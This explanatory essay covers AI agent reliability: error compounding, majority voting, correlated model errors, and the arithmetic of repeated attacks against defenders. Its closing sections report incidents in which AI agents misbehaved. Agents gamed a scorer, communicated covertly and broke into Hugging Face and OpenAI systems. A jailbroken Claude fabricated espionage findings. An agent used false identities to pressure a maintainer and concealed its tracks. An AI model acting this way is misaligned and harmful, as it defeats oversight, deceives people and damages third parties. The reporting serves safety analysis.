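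Self-conditioning, in which each uncorrected mistake makes the next one more likely, matters only for tasks in which an agent could still recover from an error. If one error is enough to ruin the task, later errors make no difference. Subtle failures would be especially damaging in recoverable tasks because they stay in the record unnoticed.

### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

As horizons grow, agents become more reliable on tasks of a given length, but not on the longer tasks they have only just become capable of. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, the same rate within the margin of error. An agent that succeeded at 80% of 15-minute tasks and half of one-hour tasks would therefore go on to succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and half of four-hour tasks.

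This partly answers Marcus (2026), who argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success does not measure reliable performance at all. The 50% horizon is a low standard, but so far the horizon at a higher success rate has risen with it. Nobody knows whether the 99% horizon has too, because METR would need many more tasks to measure it, most of them very short.

Rabanser and colleagues' results are less favourable, with reliability rising much less than accuracy. Their measure of reliability includes things that METR's success rates leave out, so an agent could double its time horizon and still be just as likely to fail when a task is reworded.

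Reliability on everyday work also seems to lag behind METR's figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on how OpenAI's staff use its models to show that, between June and October 2026, the length of real task the models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The research institute Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and a model that falls short of an employee can still be very useful. But these results agree with METR's own finding that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

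### Where the compounding model breaks down

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ treats every error as final, but in practice agents often see an error message and try again. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model, and found that the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. In the published version of their paper, they name this ability, along with greater reliability, as a main reason horizons have grown.

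Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors. The rate of errors that survive is then ε(1 − c), and the chance of completing the task becomes

P = (1 − ε(1 − c))ⁿ

For a task of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate, repairing nine errors in ten raises the chance of success from 0.004% to 37%. Repairing 99 in 100 raises it to 90%. Catching and repairing an error therefore does as much good as not making it. The Bun project could not have succeeded if each of its 16,000 compiler errors had been permanent. An agent is limited by its rate of uncaught errors, which depends on how subtle the errors are and how good the verifier is. Comparing the answers of several copies of the agent may catch some of the errors the verifier misses.

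Many tasks also allow several routes to the same result. If an agent must complete 20 steps and fails each one 10% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. If every step has a second route that also fails 10% of the time, and the agent can tell when the first has failed, it completes the task 82% of the time. This assumes the two routes fail for unrelated reasons. An agent that has misread its instructions will probably fail on both, as GPT-5 did when it submitted five wrong fixes for the same bug.

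Some long jobs consist of many short ones. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because an agent can do each without getting the others right. Translating a program file by file is partly like this, since a mistake in one file need not spoil the next. A system with a time horizon of a few hours could therefore do months of work, if someone can divide the work into pieces and check each one. A short horizon limits an agent most on work that can't be split, such as tracking down a fault that changes with every attempted repair.

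An agent can repair a mistake or try a second route only if the mistake leaves it free to continue. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't restore it. METR's tasks are rarely like this. In a list of how its tasks differ from real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks are punishing. Time horizons therefore probably overstate how far an agent would get on a task where one mistake ends the attempt. The compounding formula may still be a fair first estimate for a plan that depends on months of secrecy, with ε as the chance that a step gives the plan away.

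## Combining unreliable parts into a more reliable whole

An agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't notice, and subtle failures are easy to miss. One way to expose them is redundancy, in which several components do the same step separately and the system compares their results. If the components rarely make the same mistake, a wrong answer will usually differ from the others. Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts this way, so an AI system can be more reliable than its components. But redundancy works only under certain conditions, and many AI tasks don't meet them.

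### Majority voting

Suppose three components answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. The system takes the majority answer, which is wrong if two or three of the components are wrong. There are three possible pairs of components, and the chance that a particular pair is wrong while the third component is right is ε²(1 − ε). The chance that all three are wrong is ε³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

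3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

Suppose three components answer the same question and the system takes the majority answer. If each component is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time, or about once in 3,400 questions. The system does three times the work of a single component and makes about a thirty-fourth as many errors. With five components, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 questions.

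Voting increases the error rate if the components are usually wrong. Three components that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time. If a question has more than two possible answers, voting can help even when each component is right less than half the time, because the wrong votes can be split among several answers. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, analysed systems that choose the most common answer, even if it falls short of a majority. If there are r possible answers and all the wrong ones are equally likely, adding components helps as long as each is right more than 1/r of the time. With ten possible answers, 11% would be enough, although it would take a great many components. In practice, one wrong answer is often more common than the rest, which raises the required accuracy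 towards a half.

A group can also do worse than its best member. McAllister and colleagues simulated five components whose accuracy ranged from 36% to 82%. A strict majority of the five was right 73.5% of the time, so using the best component alone would have been more accurate.

### Von Neumann's construction

The formula for a majority vote assumes that the count is correct. But in an early computer, the device that counted the votes would have been made of the same unreliable parts as everything else. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) showed how to build a reliable machine from such parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures at the California Institute of Technology published in 1956. As Sun (2025) explains in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, the worry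 was that errors might build up along the long chain of events in a large computation until the output had little to do with the input.

The machines in the lectures consist of simple components, each of which receives a few on-or-off signals and sends out one. A majority gate sends out whatever most of its inputs say. Suppose each of three inputs is wrong with probability x, independently of the others, and the gate itself sends out the opposite of what it should with probability ε. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. The probability of a wrong output is

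x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

If a gate that outputs the majority of its three inputs fails 1% of the time, and each input is wrong 10% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Three such outputs, each from its own gate and its own inputs, can feed another gate, whose output is wrong 1.4% of the time. One more layer reduces the error rate to about 1.06%, and with further layers it settles near 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last gate still fails 1% of the time.

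If the gates fail 20% of the time, the same arrangement makes the signal less reliable. When the inputs are wrong 10% of the time, the output is wrong 22% of the time after one stage, 27% after two and 31% after three. The error rate approaches 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

A gate that takes the majority of three inputs can strengthen a weak signal only if the gate itself fails less than one time in six. When a signal is only slightly better than a coin toss, taking the majority of three copies multiplies its lead over chance by 3/2. If the gate fails with probability ε, its failures multiply that lead by (1 − 2ε). The signal improves only if (3/2)(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which means that ε must be less than 1/6. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) credits Hajek and Weller with first establishing this limit for three-input gates, in networks that use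 each intermediate result only once. Its formula for larger gates puts the limit at about 23% for gates with five inputs.

Von Neumann extended the idea to a whole machine by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires and each component with a small network that works on bundles. A bundle counts as "on" if nearly all of its wires are on, and as "off" if very few are. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) identifies the design's main feature as alternating between stages that compute and stages that correct errors. The correcting stages fix wires that differ from the rest of their bundle before there are too many of them. If the components fail independently and rarely enough, the designer can make a wrong result as unlikely as desired by using thicker bundles.

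A reliable circuit built from unreliable gates has to be larger and slower than one with perfect parts, because it needs many parallel paths to make up for the information lost at each gate. Sun explains a result showing that a gate that fails with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives about the original input. At a failure rate of 1%, a single chain of 100 gates would pass on less than 2% of that information.

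In an AI system, an ordinary program can count the votes, and it almost never miscounts. Von Neumann's threshold then matters less, and each component only needs to be right more than half the time. The threshold matters again if another model has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, or which is better. That model is also unreliable, and the whole system can't be much more reliable than that model.

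### Decisions with many acceptable answers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered in 2016 whether redundancy could also make open-ended decisions more reliable. He was interested in building a capable agent from many weaker ones, but combining them carelessly multiplies the risk. If a decision depends on ten agents, each with a 1% chance of going badly wrong, it has nearly a 10% chance of being bad. He therefore wanted a second procedure, reliability amplification, that would combine several copies of a usually well-behaved agent into one that behaves well more consistently.

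His simplest version uses three agents. Each has a small probability ε of being bad, meaning it works against the people it is supposed to serve. The agents discuss the decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.

Two or more of the three agents are bad only about 3ε² of the time. More often, about 3ε of the time, just one is bad. If the system chose one of the three proposals at random, it would pick the bad one in a third of these cases, so the overall chance of a bad action would be 3ε × 1/3 = ε, the same as for a single agent. The vote helps only if the two good agents can recognise each other's proposals as good. If they always can, the chance of a bad action falls to about 3ε². If they do only somewhat better than chance, the improvement is smaller, though repeating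 the procedure might increase it.

Christiano gave several reasons why this is harder than correcting errors in a computation. Components that work correctly all agree on a calculation because it has one right answer, but an open-ended decision may have many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among the 100 at random. Three good agents will probably give three different answers. If they can't tell which of the others' answers are good, no vote can reduce the chance of a bad answer below 1%.

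A decision may also be one step in a longer plan. Three agents might propose three different first moves, each sensible only as part of that agent's own plan. Choosing one move commits the system to one agent's plan, and if that agent later fails, the others lack the information to continue it. To keep the benefit of redundancy, the agents would have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry on.

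Christiano also assumed that the agents were about equally able. An exceptionally able bad agent could propose something with a flaw the others can't see. It could also steer the group towards whichever of two good agents' proposals is more likely to fail. Adding agents then increases the danger, because a group of three is about three times as likely as a single agent to include a bad one. Even without such an agent, discussion takes time that each agent could have spent on the decision itself.

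In this argument, the agent has the same small chance of failing on every question. If the agent nearly always fails on some questions, voting makes failure on them even more likely. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, but it is serious for language models, which often get the same question wrong repeatedly.

### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, a team based mainly at the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company, used voting to get a language model through a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models usually solved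 the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time as the number grew.

Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves and asked the model for each one separately. Each request contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next request. No request included the text of earlier ones, so the model's past reasoning couldn't confuse it. But a wrong position would have spoiled every move after it.

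To prevent this, the system asked for each move several times. It accepted an answer only when that answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all of its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the system chooses the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If errors are independent, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows the result for 20 disks.

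| Error rate for one answer | No voting | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 0.1% | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

Each extra vote by which the winning answer must lead makes a wrong choice about 100 times less likely at a 1% error rate, and about 1,000 times less likely at 0.1%. The required lead therefore grows very slowly with the length of the task, and the total computation grows only a little faster than the number of steps. This requires splitting the task into small steps. If each request covered many moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the computation needed to reach a decision would rise exponentially with the number of moves per request.

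The system also threw away answers that showed signs of confusion, which were those in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

Before starting, the team tested several models on a sample of moves and calculated that GPT-4.1 mini would be the cheapest commercial model for the whole job. It is a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars. The team required the winning answer to lead by three votes, so each move needed at least three answers and the full run needed more than three million.

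The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. It settled the great majority of moves after the first three votes, although one took 18 rounds. Errors in individual votes were not entirely independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often than that when Meyerson and colleagues counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers removed some of the excess. A few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason.

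The experiment shows that a system of error-prone components can complete a long task. But the Towers of Hanoi suited the method unusually well. The model received a working procedure, so it didn't have to find one. The position of the disks contained everything it needed to know about the previous moves. Each move had one correct answer, and a program could compare the model's answers character by character. The team could also work out the correct answers in advance, so it could measure the model's error rate and choose a suitable lead before paying for the full run. Incorrect answers did no harm as long as they were outvoted.

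Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle. They were testing whether a model could carry out a strategy, not whether it could think of one. They leave open whether important real problems can be split into steps this small, and how an AI system would find the right way to split them. They have begun to experiment with agents that divide up a problem themselves and vote on the division, starting with multiplying large numbers.

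They also suggest that such systems would be safer than a single powerful model, because people could limit what each small agent sees and does. Those limits might make it harder for a misaligned agent to carry out its own plan. But they could also make misuse easier, since an agent that sees only one small step can't tell whether the whole task is harmful.

### Errors that several programs share

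Redundancy works well for physical parts that wear out, because they tend to fail at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this does not automatically apply to software, whose failures come from design faults. Three copies of one program give the same wrong answer at the same time. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from the same specification and a vote among their outputs decides the result. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

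In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system without discussing it with one another. The program had to examine a set of radar points, check 15 geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

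The 27 programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the experiment. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so the shared failures didn't simply reflect what one group of students had learned in class.

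Some of the mistakes show why this happened. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes give different results with the computer's limited precision. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that tests may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

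Some supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had drawn a limited conclusion from one small program. They argued that voting might still help, but that engineers should not calculate its benefit as if the versions failed independently.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models in five harnesses and asked each for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

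The agents' programs also failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the language, the harness or the model did not reliably produce different mistakes. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different harnesses, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from two closely related conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, thin triangle.

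Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that a group failed an average of 131 times in a million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst group failed 419 times, and the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Voting eliminated most of the mistakes that only one program made, but many of the shared mistakes remained. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

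These results come from one short program, which each agent wrote only once in each language. They are still good evidence against assuming that two AI systems will make different mistakes because different companies built them. Shape of Code remarks that AI-written code may not need to become as reliable as a compiler if developers can ensure that the mistakes are uncorrelated. So far, using different models and languages has only partly achieved this.

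### How often language models make the same mistake

Correlated errors also occur outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used existing records of models answering multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In a set covering 71 models, with four options per question, they agreed 60% of the time; if they had chosen wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

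Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar errors. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues report that a separate study from the same year, by Goel and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. That study used a measure that also accounts for how much probability a model gives each option.

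Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the effect. Test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and if an answer key contains a mistake, models that agree on the right answer will appear to share an error. The models in the study are also older than today's. But models trained on much of the same text are likely to pick up some of the same misconceptions, and Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when models rated job applicants' CVs.

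Similar errors also make models less useful for checking one another. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges by treating their answers as correct. This method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge gave the same one. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. If a verifier has the same blind spots as the component it checks, repeating the check won't expose that component's subtle failures.

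Repeated runs of a single model can have the same problem. Some errors vary between runs because a language model chooses its words partly at random, but others recur because the model consistently misunderstands something. In Mehta's test, GPT-5 often failed to fix the same bug on all five attempts, and a vote among those attempts would not have helped. In the million-step experiment, by contrast, a preliminary test ran the model twice on 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. Voting can therefore work almost perfectly on one task and hardly at all on another.

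### What shared errors do to a long task

If components make even a modest share of their errors in common, voting loses most of its benefit on a long task. A single component with a 1% error rate per step completes the earlier 1,000-step task only 0.004% of the time. With three components whose errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of steps, so they complete the task (1 − 0.000298)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74% of the time.

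Now suppose that a fifth of each component's errors are shared, so that all the components give the same wrong answer on 0.2% of steps. Voting cannot correct these errors. Each component's other errors, on 0.8% of steps, remain independent, and they make a majority of three wrong on only about 0.02% of steps. The whole system therefore gets about 0.22% of steps wrong and completes the task (1 − 0.00219)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 11% of the time.

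| Number of components voting | Chance of success with independent errors | Chance of success if a fifth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 11% |
| 5 | 99% | 13% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 13.5% |

The shared errors alone limit the chance of success to 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%, so adding voters soon stops helping much. To reach 90%, no more than about one error in 100 could be shared, even with unlimited voters. Three voters with some shared errors are still thousands of times more likely to succeed than one component, but reducing shared errors would help far more than adding voters.

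The one-fifth share is only an illustration. The figures from Kim and colleagues can't replace it, because they describe how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at once. The true share depends on the task and is hard to measure when errors are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require. A developer could run thousands of tests without finding a shared error that would ruin a million-step task.

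### Which tasks redundancy can rescue

Redundancy can make a system reliable on a long task if the task divides into steps with definite answers and the components' errors are mostly random slips. Copying figures between records, following a written procedure and applying a known rule to thousands of files often meet these conditions. The steps can be hard, as long as the right answer is the most common one. For this kind of work, a high error rate in each component mainly makes the system more expensive.

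Voting does little when the components all misunderstand something the task depends on. Developers can try to make the errors more varied by rewording the request or using different models, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest. A verifier that works in a completely different way is often a better remedy. A compiler doesn't learn from the same text as a language model, so there is no reason to expect it to miss the same errors. In the Bun project, the compiler found thousands of mistakes made by copies of Claude, though it could not catch incorrect code that was valid Rust.

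A system that can safely stop needs only two components. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose wing-flap controls ran two different programs and disconnected if the results differed by too much, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. Swedish railways used a similar arrangement that turned the signals red when the results differed. Two components can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, but the disagreement makes a subtle failure obvious. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one step in 10,000. The system stops on about one step in 50, so this design suits tasks where a pause does little harm.

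Redundancy can also help with steps that can't be undone, because the components can compare their answers before the system acts. In the imagined attack on a power grid, several copies of an agent could check a command before sending it, so that one copy's mistake would not reveal the intrusion. But if the copies shared a false belief about what sets off the alarm, they would all approve the wrong command. Predicting how the defenders will respond is even harder, since there may be many reasonable predictions and no way to test them in advance. An attacker could use redundancy to make the routine parts of the plan very reliable and still fail because of one shared misjudgement.

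## When a system that often fails needs to succeed only once

An attacker whose plan fails because of one misjudgement can sometimes try again. The argument that unreliable AI is harmless therefore holds only if nobody makes a huge number of attempts. An attacker can accept the error rate and keep trying until something works, instead of having copies of a model vote to make each attempt more reliable.

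### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and failures cost nothing. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A system that succeeds 1% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts, and a 95% chance in about 300. The chance rises with each attempt because the attacker gets nothing only if every attempt fails.

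The time and cost of each attempt matter a great deal. If one attempt takes a minute, 300 attempts take five hours. If one attempt takes two weeks in a laboratory, 300 in a row take more than 11 years.

The formula fails if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the 1% average comes from a system that can always break into one network in 100 and never into the other 99. Repeating the attack on a single network then leaves the chance of success at 1%. An attacker who would accept any network can still try 300 different ones.

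A person or program also has to recognise when an attempt succeeds. This is often easy on a computer network, because a password either opens an account or doesn't.

### When failures alert defenders

A sceptic can reply that failures are not free. A failed break-in may set off an alarm, and the defenders may then block the attacker or repair the weakness. Suppose they notice each failed attempt with probability d, and that noticing one ends all further attempts. If an attempt fails unnoticed, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), the attacker is back where it started. The chance of eventual success, S, therefore satisfies

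S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of success on each attempt (p) | Defenders notice 0.1% of failures | Defenders notice 1% | Defenders notice 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker eventually succeeds 91% of the time when defenders notice one failure in 1,000, but only 9% of the time when they notice one in ten. Making more attempts cannot raise the attacker's chances above these limits. When the chances of success and of detection on each attempt are both small, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio, so making a system ten times as likely to succeed helps an attacker about as much as making its failures a tenth as likely to be noticed.

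Detection also makes the risk of failure compound again across the stages of a plan. If an attacker can retry each stage until it succeeds or is caught, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and a 0.1% chance of detection (d), it gets through one stage 91% of the time, ten stages 39% of the time and 30 stages 6% of the time.

The sceptic's formula assumes that defenders react at once. If the attacker can make m more attempts between the first alarm and being shut out, it fails overall only if those attempts all fail too, which multiplies its chance of failure by (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 1% and d is 10%, 100 extra attempts raise the chance of success from 9% to 67%. Software can make thousands of attempts before a slow defender responds, while a human intruder might make only a few.

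If one organisation notices an attack and stops it, the attacker may still be able to try others. An attacker with a 9% chance against each of 30 organisations has a 94% chance of getting into at least one, if the outcomes are independent and the organisations don't warn one another.

### A spying campaign against 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means about five, the campaign failed against about 25 of them, but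 that could still be a good result for a group that wanted intelligence from any of its targets.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and built the software that divided the work among copies of Claude. They got the model to cooperate by claiming to be security testers. They also approved each escalation, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, and decided which data to take. This took little of their time. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

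Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check every claim.

Checking a claim can take much less work than producing it. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts to obtain a password, succeeds on 1% of them and falsely reports success on 5% of the rest. The operators receive about 60 passwords, of which about 50 are wrong. Testing 60 passwords is far less work than making 1,000 attempts by hand, so the model is still useful to them even though most of its claims are false.

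The sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic, which banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. The bans affected the attacks on every target at once because all requests to Claude went through one company. A group that ran a model on its own computers would not face this obstacle. The bans may also have come too late for some victims, since there is evidence that the group had already passed its access to other teams.

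Anthropic was investigating the misuse of its own product and could see only what the group did with Claude. It doesn't report how many actions failed, so the campaign can't be used to estimate p or d. The campaign does show that people can get results from a model that fabricates some of its findings.

### A simulated attack without defenders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often a model completes a whole attack when nobody tries to stop it. Capturing one of its simulated company networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

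A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck. But even a 30% success rate gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, and a 60% rate gives 99%. A model that fails most of the time can therefore be quite dependable for someone who can run it repeatedly.

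AISI's staff made the task easier by directing the model to attack and giving it initial access to the network. The only external limit on the model was a budget of 100 million tokens, and its results were still improving as it approached that budget.

The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts, so d was effectively zero. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of an alert that ended the attempt, the model would avoid detection only 19% of the time, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. The real risk of detection could be higher or lower, and AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

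### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 faced a real company's defences. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

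OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness didn't let anyone in. They looked for ways to cheat, and attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions recovered from 9 to 13 July. Most of them "went nowhere" (Fortune, 2026). The agents still ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

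Because the agents shared what they found, only one of them had to succeed at each step. When one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, another reproduced it and posted the details, and hundreds more switched to the attack. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

The agents were also badly wrong about their situation. Within hours of starting to communicate, some had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could simply have submitted the codes. In 2013, Amodei had wondered how much an AI could misunderstand the world without crippling itself. This misunderstanding gave the agents a reason to break into Hugging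 Face, and it didn't stop them from doing so. The attack failed at its purpose because they never found a general way to fool the scorer, but it still harmed Hugging Face.

Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but staff created the conditions for it by giving some agents enough computing time to run for days and by running the models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a highly capable research model, used only internally, was the main cause.

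OpenAI also had a warning on 4 July, when agents overloaded a shared store of software packages and it broke down. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests and replaced the store with a clean copy, then approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were using the new copy to exchange messages. The sceptic's formula assumes that noticing a failure ends the attempts, but OpenAI noticed this one and restarted the tests with another weakness still open.

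Luck and the victim's own defences ended the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all of the attack's main coordinators, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The attackers had spread through several parts of the company's network over a weekend, and it has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

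Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Axios reports that agents had meanwhile also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will now alert staff to a problem within 30 minutes and pause the work automatically if they don't resolve it. Faster responses reduce the number of attempts that software can make after its first visible failure.

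Wijk and colleagues warn that some details may be wrong because they had to use error-prone AI agents to read most of the records. The number of failed actions doesn't depend on that analysis, though, because it comes from Hugging Face.

### Unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs

Later in July, agents in one of AISI's own tests also acted against real people. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and most came from one agent's sustained effort.

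That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An agent can easily create false identities, so exposing one doesn't necessarily end the attempts. An agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, which gave them a head start.

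AISI's staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to test the limits of what the models could do. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is not sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

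The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, a security alert about unusual data leaving a test machine led AISI to stop every run within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents, so the alert came from AISI's general security system. AISI found no harm from the activity, but it judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

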